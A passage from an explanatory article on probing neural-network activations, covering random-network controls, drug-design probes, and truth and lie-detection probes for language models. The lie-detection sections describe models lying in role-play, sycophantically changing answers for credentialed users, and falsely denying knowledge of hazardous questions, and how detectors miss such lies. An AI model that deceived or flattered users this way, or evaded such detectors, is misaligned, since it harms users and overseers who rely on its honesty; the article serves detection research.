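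The comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* weaken that conclusion. One commenter passed artificial vectors through ten random layers and found that the XOR did become readable if the input repeated each feature many times, as transformers often do. Another pointed out that some of Marks's probes had scored well below 50%, which turned out to be an effect of splitting a small balanced dataset. Marks then checked the method on 10,000 new texts to rule out such scores.

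The original finding may not be general either. One reader tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model and reached at most 75% accuracy. Others tried the small Pythia-70M and beat 75% only in the last layer of one training snapshot. Marks also tested only one shuffled copy of LLaMA, which is enough to show that the architecture and the scale of the weights don't guarantee a readable XOR, but not how often a random network would succeed.

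### How far the datasets explain the ties

If random networks score well because their probes recognise familiar words, a trained network's advantage should grow when those words are removed. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) tested this by comparing BERT and RoBERTa with copies whose weights were all random, on 17 datasets for edge probing, the kind of task Voita and Titov used.

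They first looked for test items that a probe could get right by memorising, meaning items whose text also occurs in the training data with only one label. They then removed these items and scored the same probes on the rest. The table gives accuracies in per cent for MLP probes on BERT. The scores before filtering are calculated from the published filtered scores and relative drops.

| Dataset | Items removed | Trained: all items | Random: all items | Trained: filtered | Random: filtered |
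|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.9 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Constituents (OntoNotes) | 45.0 | 79.0 | 60.4 | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Presence of a dependency (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Semantic relations (SemEval) | 3.4 | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

Filtering widened the gap between the trained and the random network from 14 to 35 points for part of speech and from 12 to 29 for named entities. It hurt the random networks more than the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. In four of the other six, the filter removed too few items to make much difference. The remaining two datasets test for a dependency between two words, and on these filtering hurt the random networks about as little as the trained ones. On one of those two, with a linear probe, the random RoBERTa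 scored below the trained one before filtering but slightly above it afterwards (64.2% against 63.9%).

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased datasets largely explain why random networks so often seem to match trained ones. Their evidence supports this for word-level tasks, with some reservations. The filter keeps only about 1,600 of the 56,684 part-of-speech items, chosen because memorising fails on them. The 35-point gap therefore measures how the networks differ on unfamiliar cases, not on ordinary text. The 97% figure also looks too high to cover only words with a single tag, since many common English words have several. It may include words that appear in the training data with other tags as well as the right one.

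The probe scores for BERT and its random copy were not close even before filtering. The near-tie that Ray Choudhury and Kalra set out to explain came from Voita and Titov's ELMo experiment, where the trained and random networks were only about 2 points apart on part of speech. That random ELMo kept its trained word vectors, which ELMo builds from spelling, so a probe could guess an unfamiliar word's tag from its ending. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised everything, including the embeddings. Their filter might produce a much smaller gap on a partly randomised ELMo, but they didn't test one.

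They also question whether description length is necessary, because simple accuracy separates the networks once the familiar items are gone. They argue partly from theory that a probe with p weights and n examples adds about (p/2) log n to the description length, whichever network supplies the vectors. But the code must also cover the labels that the probe predicts badly, and that part differs between a trained network and a random one. The online code is particularly sensitive to this difference because it adds up the probe's losses from the smallest training sets onwards. These early stages resemble the 1% condition in which Zhang and Bowman's untrained network fell behind.

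## Drug-design probes that an untrained network matched

SynFlowNet is a neural network that designs candidate drugs. In 2025, researchers trained probes on its activations to find out what chemistry they contain. Their workshop paper, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, reported that linear probes accurately detect chemical groups and concluded that "domain concepts are directly recoverable". The researchers released a longer version that November and revised it in August 2026. The revision includes most of the controls described so far, and one of them changed the conclusion by showing that an untrained network with the same architecture gave almost the same scores.

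### How SynFlowNet builds a molecule

Many programs that design drugs propose molecules that no laboratory can easily make. Cretu, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *SynFlowNet*, avoid this by letting the network use only purchasable ingredients and known reactions. It works in steps:

1. The network picks a first building block from a supplier's catalogue, usually a set of 10,000.
2. It either stops or applies one of 105 reaction templates, which are rules for how part of a molecule changes. For 92 of them it also has to pick a second ingredient.
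3. It repeats step 2 until it stops or reaches the maximum number of steps.
4. During training, a program scores the finished molecule, and this reward is the signal from which the network learns.

SynFlowNet is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It is trained to produce each molecule with a probability proportional to that molecule's reward, which gives more variety than searching for a single best molecule. The researchers probed a network whose reward was drug-likeness, measured by QED, a score from 0 to 1 that combines features such as a molecule's weight and its number of aromatic rings.

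At each step, the network receives the current molecule as a graph, in which every atom is a node with a list of features and every bond is an edge. A graph transformer turns the graph into a vector, passing information between atoms much as a language model passes it between words. Small MLPs then use the vector to choose the next step.

### Eleven properties of 32,054 molecules

The researchers stored these 256-number vectors for 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes on them to predict eleven properties. They derived the labels from the output of RDKit, a chemistry program. The last column shows what they removed from a comparison classifier, described below.

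| Property | What the probe predicts | Removed from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | Whether the molecule contains boron (92 do) | Boron count |
| Halogen | Whether it contains fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine (16,005 do) | Halogen count |
| Aromaticity | Whether it contains an aromatic ring (29,045 do) | Ring counts |
| Urea | Whether it contains a urea group (306 do) | Nothing |
| Drug-likeness | QED | Nothing |
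| Molecular weight | Weight | Nothing |
| Size | Weight divided by 500, capped at 2 | Nothing |
| Polarity | Polar surface area divided by 200, capped at 2 | Nothing |
| Lipophilicity | Estimated preference for oil over water | Nothing |
| Flexibility | Rotatable bonds divided by 10, capped at 2 | Rotatable-bond count |
| Complexity | A score that falls as the number of rings rises | Ring counts |

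The first four properties are yes-or-no, scored by AUROC because boron and urea are rare. The other seven are numerical, scored by R². Size is molecular weight on another scale, so only ten of the eleven properties are distinct.

### Four controls that keep the trained network

With shuffled labels, AUROC should be about 0.5 and R² slightly below zero. A linear probe with 256 weights and about 29,000 training molecules fits a little noise, which lowers its R² on new molecules by roughly 256/29,000, or 0.01. The real scores are far higher, with an R² of 0.586 for drug-likeness and an AUROC of 0.92 for urea. If a tenth of the molecules are held out, the test set contains about 31 molecules with urea, and a useless probe's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, which puts 0.92 about eight standard deviations above chance. For boron, with only about nine positive test molecules,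 the standard deviation is nearly 0.1, and a single shuffle would provide little information.

The surface baseline used chemical counts and fingerprints, which list the small arrangements of atoms in a molecule. The researchers removed any count that defines the property being probed. With a boron count, for example, the baseline would detect boron perfectly and no probe could beat it. But SynFlowNet's input includes each atom's type, so removing the count gives the probe an advantage. A probe that beats the reduced baseline may only be recovering information that was already in the network's input. The removal may also be incomplete. If the baseline includes the number of atoms of each element, molecular weight can still be calculated from those counts and the atomic masses.

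The third control was a split by scaffold. A molecule's scaffold consists of its rings and the chains that link them, without the side chains. SynFlowNet reuses building blocks, so a random split can put closely related molecules in both the training and test sets, as with the word forms "dog" and "Dog" in the Pythia study. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on molecules whose scaffolds didn't occur in the training set.

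Finally, they used five probe seeds, each with its own data split. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings* (2022) found that different splits changed molecular probe results by about 2%, while different initial weights changed them by less than 0.01%. Five seeds that changed only the initial weights would therefore have given nearly identical results and missed the variation between splits. In the SynFlowNet study, urea had the widest spread, at ±0.024, because so few molecules contain it.

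These four controls did not overturn the claim that SynFlowNet had learned chemistry, and they could not have, because the activations always come from the trained network. The controls change the labels, the classifier's input or the choice of molecules, so high scores can pass all four even if training contributed nothing.

### The untrained network's scores

The researchers then ran the same molecules through an untrained network of the same architecture and trained the same probes on its vectors. Every score came within 0.036 of the trained network's. For drug-likeness, the property that SynFlowNet's training had rewarded, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained one 0.586. The untrained network scored slightly higher for size. Shuffled labels would give an R² of about zero, so the untrained network's drug-likeness probe also passes that control easily.

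All eleven labels are calculated from the molecule's structure, which the network also receives. Random layers preserve much of their input, as the randomised copies of BERT did, so a probe can learn the rest of the calculation from its labelled examples.

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, had already found that randomly initialised networks encode some molecular properties as well as pretrained ones. They also trained linear probes directly on the raw input features. These probes detected aromatic rings with an AUROC of 0.972 and averaged 0.844 over ten chemical groups, compared with 0.996 for the best trained network. Other properties depended much more on the network. The raw features gave an R² of only 0.033 for the number of carbon atoms, while a trained network called GraphGPS reached 0.898. A researcher therefore has to run the control for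 each property rather than assume that the input explains every high score.

The tie is more informative for some of SynFlowNet's properties than for others. In a separate set of probes on the trained network, AUROC for aromatic rings, fluorine, chlorine and bromine was 1.0000. If an untrained network scores nearly as high on such properties, the test is too easy to reveal a benefit from training. Drug-likeness is a better test because an R² of 0.586 leaves plenty of room for a trained network to outperform an untrained one, and SynFlowNet's trained network barely did.

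A gap of up to 0.036 still allows for a small contribution from training. For drug-likeness, however, the gap is only 0.005, and an R² of this size measured on about 3,200 molecules has a standard error of roughly 0.01. (Comparing the networks on the same molecules cancels some of this error, so a gap of 0.005 could be real, but it would be tiny.)

### What the researchers claimed before and after

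The separate probes covered 40 chemical groups and had an average AUROC of about 0.95. In the November 2025 version, the researchers took these scores as evidence that SynFlowNet's representations were chemically meaningful, disentangled and transferable to other prediction tasks. They also wrote that the representations aligned closely with medicinal chemists' prior knowledge.

The August 2026 revision reports the same 40 scores but concludes only that simple classifiers can access the information. It attributes the decodability of the physicochemical properties to the architecture and the atom features, and warns against treating high probe scores alone as evidence of learned chemistry.

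The revision's summary goes slightly too far by extending this explanation to functional groups. The researchers ran the untrained control for the eleven properties in the table, which include urea and three other structural features, but not for the 40 chemical groups. Nobody knows, for example, whether an untrained network would match the trained one's AUROC of 0.830 for ketones. The researchers state in an appendix to the revision that this remains untested.

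The researchers compared which groups tend to occur together in the probes' predictions and in the molecules themselves. The predictions showed clearer clusters of polar groups, and in the November version they took this to mean that the model generalises. In the revision, they also withdrew this interpretation and called the comparison descriptive. Linear probes that rely on similar directions will make correlated predictions whether or not the model generalises, so the clearer clusters could come from the probes.

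Another early claim was that SynFlowNet spreads drug-likeness over simpler factors such as size and polarity instead of storing it in a single dimension. To find these factors, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder that compressed each vector from 256 numbers to 128. A three-layer network predicted polarity from the compressed vectors with an R² of 0.918 and size with 0.711, but drug-likeness with only 0.251. The linear probe on the full vectors reached 0.586 for drug-likeness, so the compression seems to have lost much of that information, and the low score is weak evidence about how SynFlowNet itself stores drug-likeness.

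The researchers kept narrower conclusions. A larger autoencoder reconstructs the vectors better than the compressed one at a similar level of sparsity. Some of its features respond to particular substructures, such as boron or a single halogen, but only a small share recur when the researchers retrain the autoencoder with another seed. Setting a feature to zero changes the probes' scores for specific properties. This shows that the probes rely on the feature, but not that SynFlowNet uses it to choose a reaction.

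### Better molecules from similar vectors

The reward used in training affects which molecules SynFlowNet builds. Cretu and colleagues report an average QED of 0.74 for molecules from a network rewarded for drug-likeness. Networks rewarded only for binding to a protein averaged 0.59 with up to three steps per molecule and 0.27 with up to four. The researchers probed a different network, and this comparison doesn't include an untrained one.

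This is compatible with the tie because the probes predict properties of a molecule as it stands, while SynFlowNet has to choose a step that will lead to a good molecule later. The researchers also trained a new probe for each network. If training moved information about drug-likeness to where SynFlowNet's own MLPs could use it, the new probe would learn to read it there and score about the same. A probe that predicts the final reward from an unfinished molecule would come closer to testing what the network learned.

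The size of the probing dataset may matter too, as it did for Zhang and Bowman's untrained BiLSTM. The SynFlowNet probes were trained on tens of thousands of molecules. With a few hundred, probes on the trained network might outperform those on the untrained one.

The researchers analysed a single trained network, and its checkpoint no longer exists, so nobody can test whether changing its activations changes the molecules it builds. They released the stored vectors from both the trained and the untrained network, so others can still rerun the probes on smaller samples.

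The researchers didn't run the untrained control on the scaffold split, so the tie holds only for test molecules that may resemble the training molecules. The released vectors should also make it possible to run that control. If the trained network did clearly better on unfamiliar scaffolds, that would be evidence that its training had produced more general chemical features.

Another molecular network did pass this test. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) used a scaffold split to test linear probes for antibiotic activity. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-ranked molecules are mostly true positives. Probes scored 0.159 on the pretrained network, compared with 0.082 on an untrained copy and 0.112 on 217 standard chemical descriptors. One likely reason for the difference from SynFlowNet is that no simple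 formula gives antibiotic activity from a molecule's structure, so learned features can help a probe more. On a second task, however, the pretrained network did not beat a standard fingerprint.

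## Truth probes tested on more than one dataset

A scaffold split makes the test molecules less similar to the training molecules, but both still come from the same collection. Researchers who study whether language models represent truth have gone further by testing their probes on new topics, sentence forms and kinds of lie.

Researchers use truth probes to test whether a language model's activations contain a *truth direction*. In its simplest form, this is a single vector w whose dot product with an activation h is higher for true statements than for false ones, whatever the statements are about. A probe that found this direction using simple facts could then detect lies about things users can't check.

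Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on activations from true and false statements about several subjects. The networks also worked on a subject left out of the training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". These probes were more than 97% accurate when trained and tested on statements from the same dataset, according to *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a later study on LessWrong.

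These scores don't establish what the probes detected. In the city dataset, an affirmative statement is true exactly when its city and country belong together, and true statements are also more likely to appear in ordinary text. A probe that detects either feature will do well on held-out statements. Long vectors make this problem worse. One version of the dataset has 1,116 training statements and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so many directions fit the labels perfectly, and the training data can't show which will work on other data.

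### Why "not" can reverse a probe

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports in its survey of earlier work that the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers fell by roughly 20% when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." This statement is true even though Paris and Australia are not usually associated.

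Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested how this failure depends on the layer. They trained linear probes on affirmative city statements throughout the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

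Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had proposed a geometry that explains such reversals. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

τ t_G + τ p t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that reverses under negation. If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always +1 and the probe has no way to tell t_G from t_P. Suppose it uses their sum as its direction, and the two are perpendicular. The part of its score that depends on truth is

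τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²) for affirmative statements

τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) for negated statements

So the probe reverses on negated statements whenever t_P is longer than t_G. A feature for whether the city and the country belong together would behave like t_P. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G only about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. This pattern matches where the probes reversed and where they recovered.

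Negated statements also help test whether a probe merely detects likely text. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one of the researchers behind the city dataset reported a correlation of −0.63 between truth and likelihood for negated city statements in LLaMA-2-70B. Truth probes still often worked on such statements, so likelihood alone can't explain their success.

### How to read a transfer table

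Researchers usually present these tests as a square table, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The numbers in this example are invented AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on affirmative cities | Tested on negated cities | Tested on affirmative translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cities | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Affirmative translations | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

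The diagonal gives the ordinary held-out scores, and the other six cells show transfer. The negated column shows that the probes hadn't found truth, but a researcher who tested only cities and translations in affirmative form would see scores of 0.95 and 0.96 and might conclude otherwise.

Reversing the probe's sign would turn an AUROC of 0.04 into 0.96, so the activations contain information about truth. But a researcher needs labels from the new dataset to know that the sign is wrong, and someone using the probe as a detector won't have them. A score this far below 0.5 usually means the probe relies on a feature that correlates positively with truth in the training data and negatively in the test data. A score only slightly below 0.5 may be noise.

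*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a probe's transfer as the average of the off-diagonal cells. In the example this average is 0.36, which is not close to any of the six cells, because some show near-perfect transfer and others near-perfect reversal. A paper should therefore print the whole table.

The diagonal, where the probe is trained and tested on the same kind of data, also gives the ceiling for each column. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57, but one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so most of the shortfall is due to poor transfer. For equations with three operations, one set-up scored only 0.59 even when trained on the same kind of equation, so a low score after training on other data would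 be little evidence of poor transfer.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It divided each probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the best accuracy, and the probe that generalised best recovered 92.8% on average. This is some of the strongest evidence for a shared direction, but the measure can make weak probes look good. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset gets 62.5% right, guessing recovers 80% of that accuracy. A commenter raised this problem, and the researcher replied that the best accuracies had seemed sensible but didn't publish them. Subtracting chance accuracy from both figures before dividing would fix this.

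A probe can also score perfectly across datasets without detecting lies, if the datasets share a confound. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to tell honest answers from lies in geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each, and every probe scored 1.0 on the subjects it wasn't trained on. But all the prompts for lies used the same role-play template ("Let's play a fiction game..."), and the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so a probe that detected only the template would also score 1.0.

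### Seven kinds of question with little transfer

Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict if a model's own answer is correct. They used seven question-answering datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results come from a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

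Probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions, but for most other pairs of datasets, a transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the target dataset. The cosine similarity between probe directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was mostly below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (r = 0.59).

The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for these similarities. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions rarely have a cosine further than 0.04 from zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a sizeable overlap. It is also doubtful whether these probes should share a direction. A model can represent a wrong answer as true, so a probe for correctness partly has to detect which questions are hard for the model, and the signs of difficulty may well differ between biology and arithmetic. Poor transfer of such a probe is therefore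 weaker evidence against a truth direction than poor transfer between sets of simple true and false statements.

The study's *held-out-domain test* is its most useful part. For each dataset, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on the other six together and tested it on the one left out. Performance still dropped substantially. A weighted combination of the six separate probes also fell short, even though the researchers chose its weights using labels from the target dataset. A more complex probe made of 16 small networks fell short too.

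With an ordinary threshold, probes tested on a new dataset classified 34% of wrong answers as correct on average. A calibration method designed for new tasks reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers classified as correct from 52% to 24%.

### Does failed transfer rule out a shared direction?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe's failure on other datasets doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. Training on one dataset doesn't favor a general direction over a local one that fits equally well, so the probe may miss a general direction that exists. They propose that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one.

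The researchers built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They also built datasets for two kinds of lie. In the sycophancy dataset, the model answers a science question, then changes its answer when a user with impressive credentials prefers another one. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects a false statement, the researchers count a true one as the lie.

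On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes tested on their own domain had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For instance, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But the truth probes reached only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

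The 0.28 depends on how the researchers labelled the lies. A probe that learned to treat literally true statements as lies should score below chance on ordinary facts. If it had learned only this reversal, it would have scored close to 0, so 0.28 suggests that it also learned something specific to the role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses the opposite labels for role-play, counting a false statement as a lie even if it suits the character. With those labels, the same probe would score about 0.72. A transfer table is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what counts as a lie in each dataset.

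Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe. This shows that a single direction can separate true from false in all these datasets, even though single-domain probes transfer badly in most of the pairs that involve lying.

But it doesn't show that the model itself has a general notion of truth, because a joint probe can be assembled from local ones. Suppose w₁ works only in domain 1 and w₂ only in domain 2. For an activation h from domain 1,

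(w₁ + w₂)·h = w₁·h + w₂·h

If w₂·h hardly varies in domain 1, the sum w₁ + w₂ ranks the statements there as w₁ does. The sum also works in domain 2 if w₁·h hardly varies there, even though the two domains share nothing. Azizian and colleagues found a very similar result, in which a probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues note that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones.

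To support the idea of a spectrum, they removed the joint direction from the activations, trained another joint probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. Once they had removed the directions that worked across domains, new probes could still separate true from false in the domain they were trained on but were close to chance elsewhere. This is good evidence for local directions, but the evidence for general ones still comes from probes trained on every domain they were tested on.

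A held-out-domain test of the joint probe would distinguish a general direction from an assembled one:

1. Choose a domain and keep it out of every decision, including the choice of layer, sign and threshold.
2. Train a probe on all the other domains together.
3. Test it on the domain left out.
4. Train a second probe on that domain to find the ceiling.
5. Repeat for each domain.

Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 because it gave the best transfer among their five kinds of truth, so their transfer scores for those five are slightly too high.

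Results vary among truth probes tested on more than one dataset. Azizian and colleagues' probes did badly after training on six datasets. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained robust transfer after training on more than 40. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on several lie datasets from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, leaving out a different one each time for testing. Their average AUROC on the left-out datasets was about 0.92, after excluding one difficult dataset. The probes in these studies predict different things, so the number of training datasets may not be the only reason the results differ.

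A probe trained on narrow data can also fail when the model still contains the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a study by Kumar in which a change of writing style alone reduced lie-detection probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also describes work suggesting that a new context rotates and rescales the truth direction rather than destroying it. If so, a probe that keeps the old direction will fail even though a new probe would succeed.

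Ying and colleagues report that they can predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of two probes. Instead of the plain cosine they use

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where w_A comes from the training domain, w_B from a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, this explains 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B separates its own domain almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with B's will separate it too, so a close relationship is nearly guaranteed. Computing w_B also takes labels from the test domain, so the measure can't forecast how a detector will do on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

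### Eight lie detectors and the features they rely on

A new domain differs from the old one in many ways at once, so when a probe fails to transfer, it is unclear which difference caused the failure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* therefore uses datasets that reverse one suspected shortcut at a time. It tests eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on three models.

Their main dataset has 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each question has a true answer, which the model gave as an ordinary assistant, and a false one, which it gave in character. This is too easy, because the system prompt, the opening instruction that assigns the role, reveals which answer is false. So the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Three further tests reverse a specific feature:

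- **Likelihood.** A long series of rewarded wrong answers makes the false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to answer either way.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

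These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score above 0.5 means that the probe ranks true answers higher.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
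| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
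| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six earlier probes have AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in the first column of scores. When both answers have the same prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC drops from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changes, probably because its training data had already prevented it from using the prompt.

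Nearly every earlier probe reverses on the compliance test. The exception, the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?", scores 0.956, but this isn't a success because the developers chose its sign from empirical results, and on this model that sign is wrong for two of the other tests. With the opposite sign, it would score 0.804 on the characters' own prompts and 0.044 on compliance, much like the other probes.

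The researchers conclude that many probes confuse truth with following instructions. The bracket test supports this for instructions about format, but the conclusion may not hold for instructions about a role. When both answers follow the same character prompt, the true answer also goes against the instruction, yet the probe that scores 0.032 on the bracket test scores 0.901 here.

The researchers trained the new probe on statements, negated statements and questions whose prompts require the wrong answer. The true answer to those questions is both unlikely and against the prompt's instructions, so the probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on the character test is better evidence because its training data contains no characters. Some shortcuts remain unidentified. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did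 you lie?" probe is almost perfect on all three special tests but scores 0.171 when both answers follow the same character prompt.

Al Zami and colleagues found a shortcut in the wording of lies in one dataset of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies by language models. In this dataset's lies, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. The benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. Because 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, classifying replies only by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

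To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They also scored 1,000 random directions on these replies to get a null distribution. The directions derived from deceptive and honest role-play did no better than the random ones on Llama at the middle layer. A direction derived from questions that the model could or couldn't answer separated the identical replies on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The questions still differ between the two groups, so this comparison controls only for the wording of the reply.

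A probe with a good AUROC may still be unusable as a detector. At Llama's middle layer, a probe trained with the benchmark's recipe ranks these lies well but catches none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. Scores can shift between datasets but keep their order, and such a shift doesn't change AUROC. A study of a detector should therefore also report how many lies the detector catches at a threshold fixed in advance.

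When a probe is trained on one kind of lie and tested on another, its loss in performance varies widely, even within a single model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found drops in AUROC of 0.18 to 0.49 on Llama. The smallest drop was for a type of lie whose prompts can also instruct the model to lie. Making the probes 25 times larger raised transfer by only 0.03 on average.

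### Using 113 datasets to compare methods

Testing on several datasets can mean any of three things. *Rift* repeated one test within a single kind of prompt, which guards against a result that holds only for a few facts. Azizian and colleagues tested probes on kinds of question that were missing from their training data. A researcher may also train and test a probe separately on each of many datasets to find out which probing method works best in general. Even a very thorough comparison of this kind may not show whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another.

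Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made such a comparison with 113 yes-or-no datasets, including front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and Manhattan place names. They asked whether probes work better on features from sparse autoencoders, which Heap and colleagues tested on randomised transformers, than on ordinary activations. They reasoned that if these features correspond to real concepts, a probe should need fewer examples to find the right one.

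For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes in the training data and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five methods trained on the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-9B, ranging from logistic regression to an MLP. They then imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one with the best validation score and reports its test score. They tested whether this researcher does better when the available methods include the sparse-autoencoder probes.

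With plenty of balanced data, the researcher picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Using few examples or unbalanced classes didn't change the overall result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression on mislabelled data, where validation scores are unreliable, and again found no advantage.

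In a separate test of transfer on eight datasets with altered inputs, the sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The 113 ordinary tests would not have revealed this drop.

Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't obtain that dataset, but they offer two explanations for the result. Sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, so Bricken and colleagues may have used a favourable one by chance. The baseline may also have been too weak. Bricken and colleagues' probes took the maximum of each feature over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues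 did the same and compared the result with an ordinary probe on the last token, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also use all the tokens.

These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the text mentions 60. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% would then be a difference of only five datasets. The main comparison has a firmer basis, with 113 datasets, but they aren't all independent tests because several are closely related, such as those about historical figures.

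Using many datasets doesn't remove the shortcuts in each one either. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a feature that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Averaging over many such datasets shows which method best predicts the labels, including labels that are wrong or can be predicted from punctuation.

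## Repeated training runs and the spread between seeds

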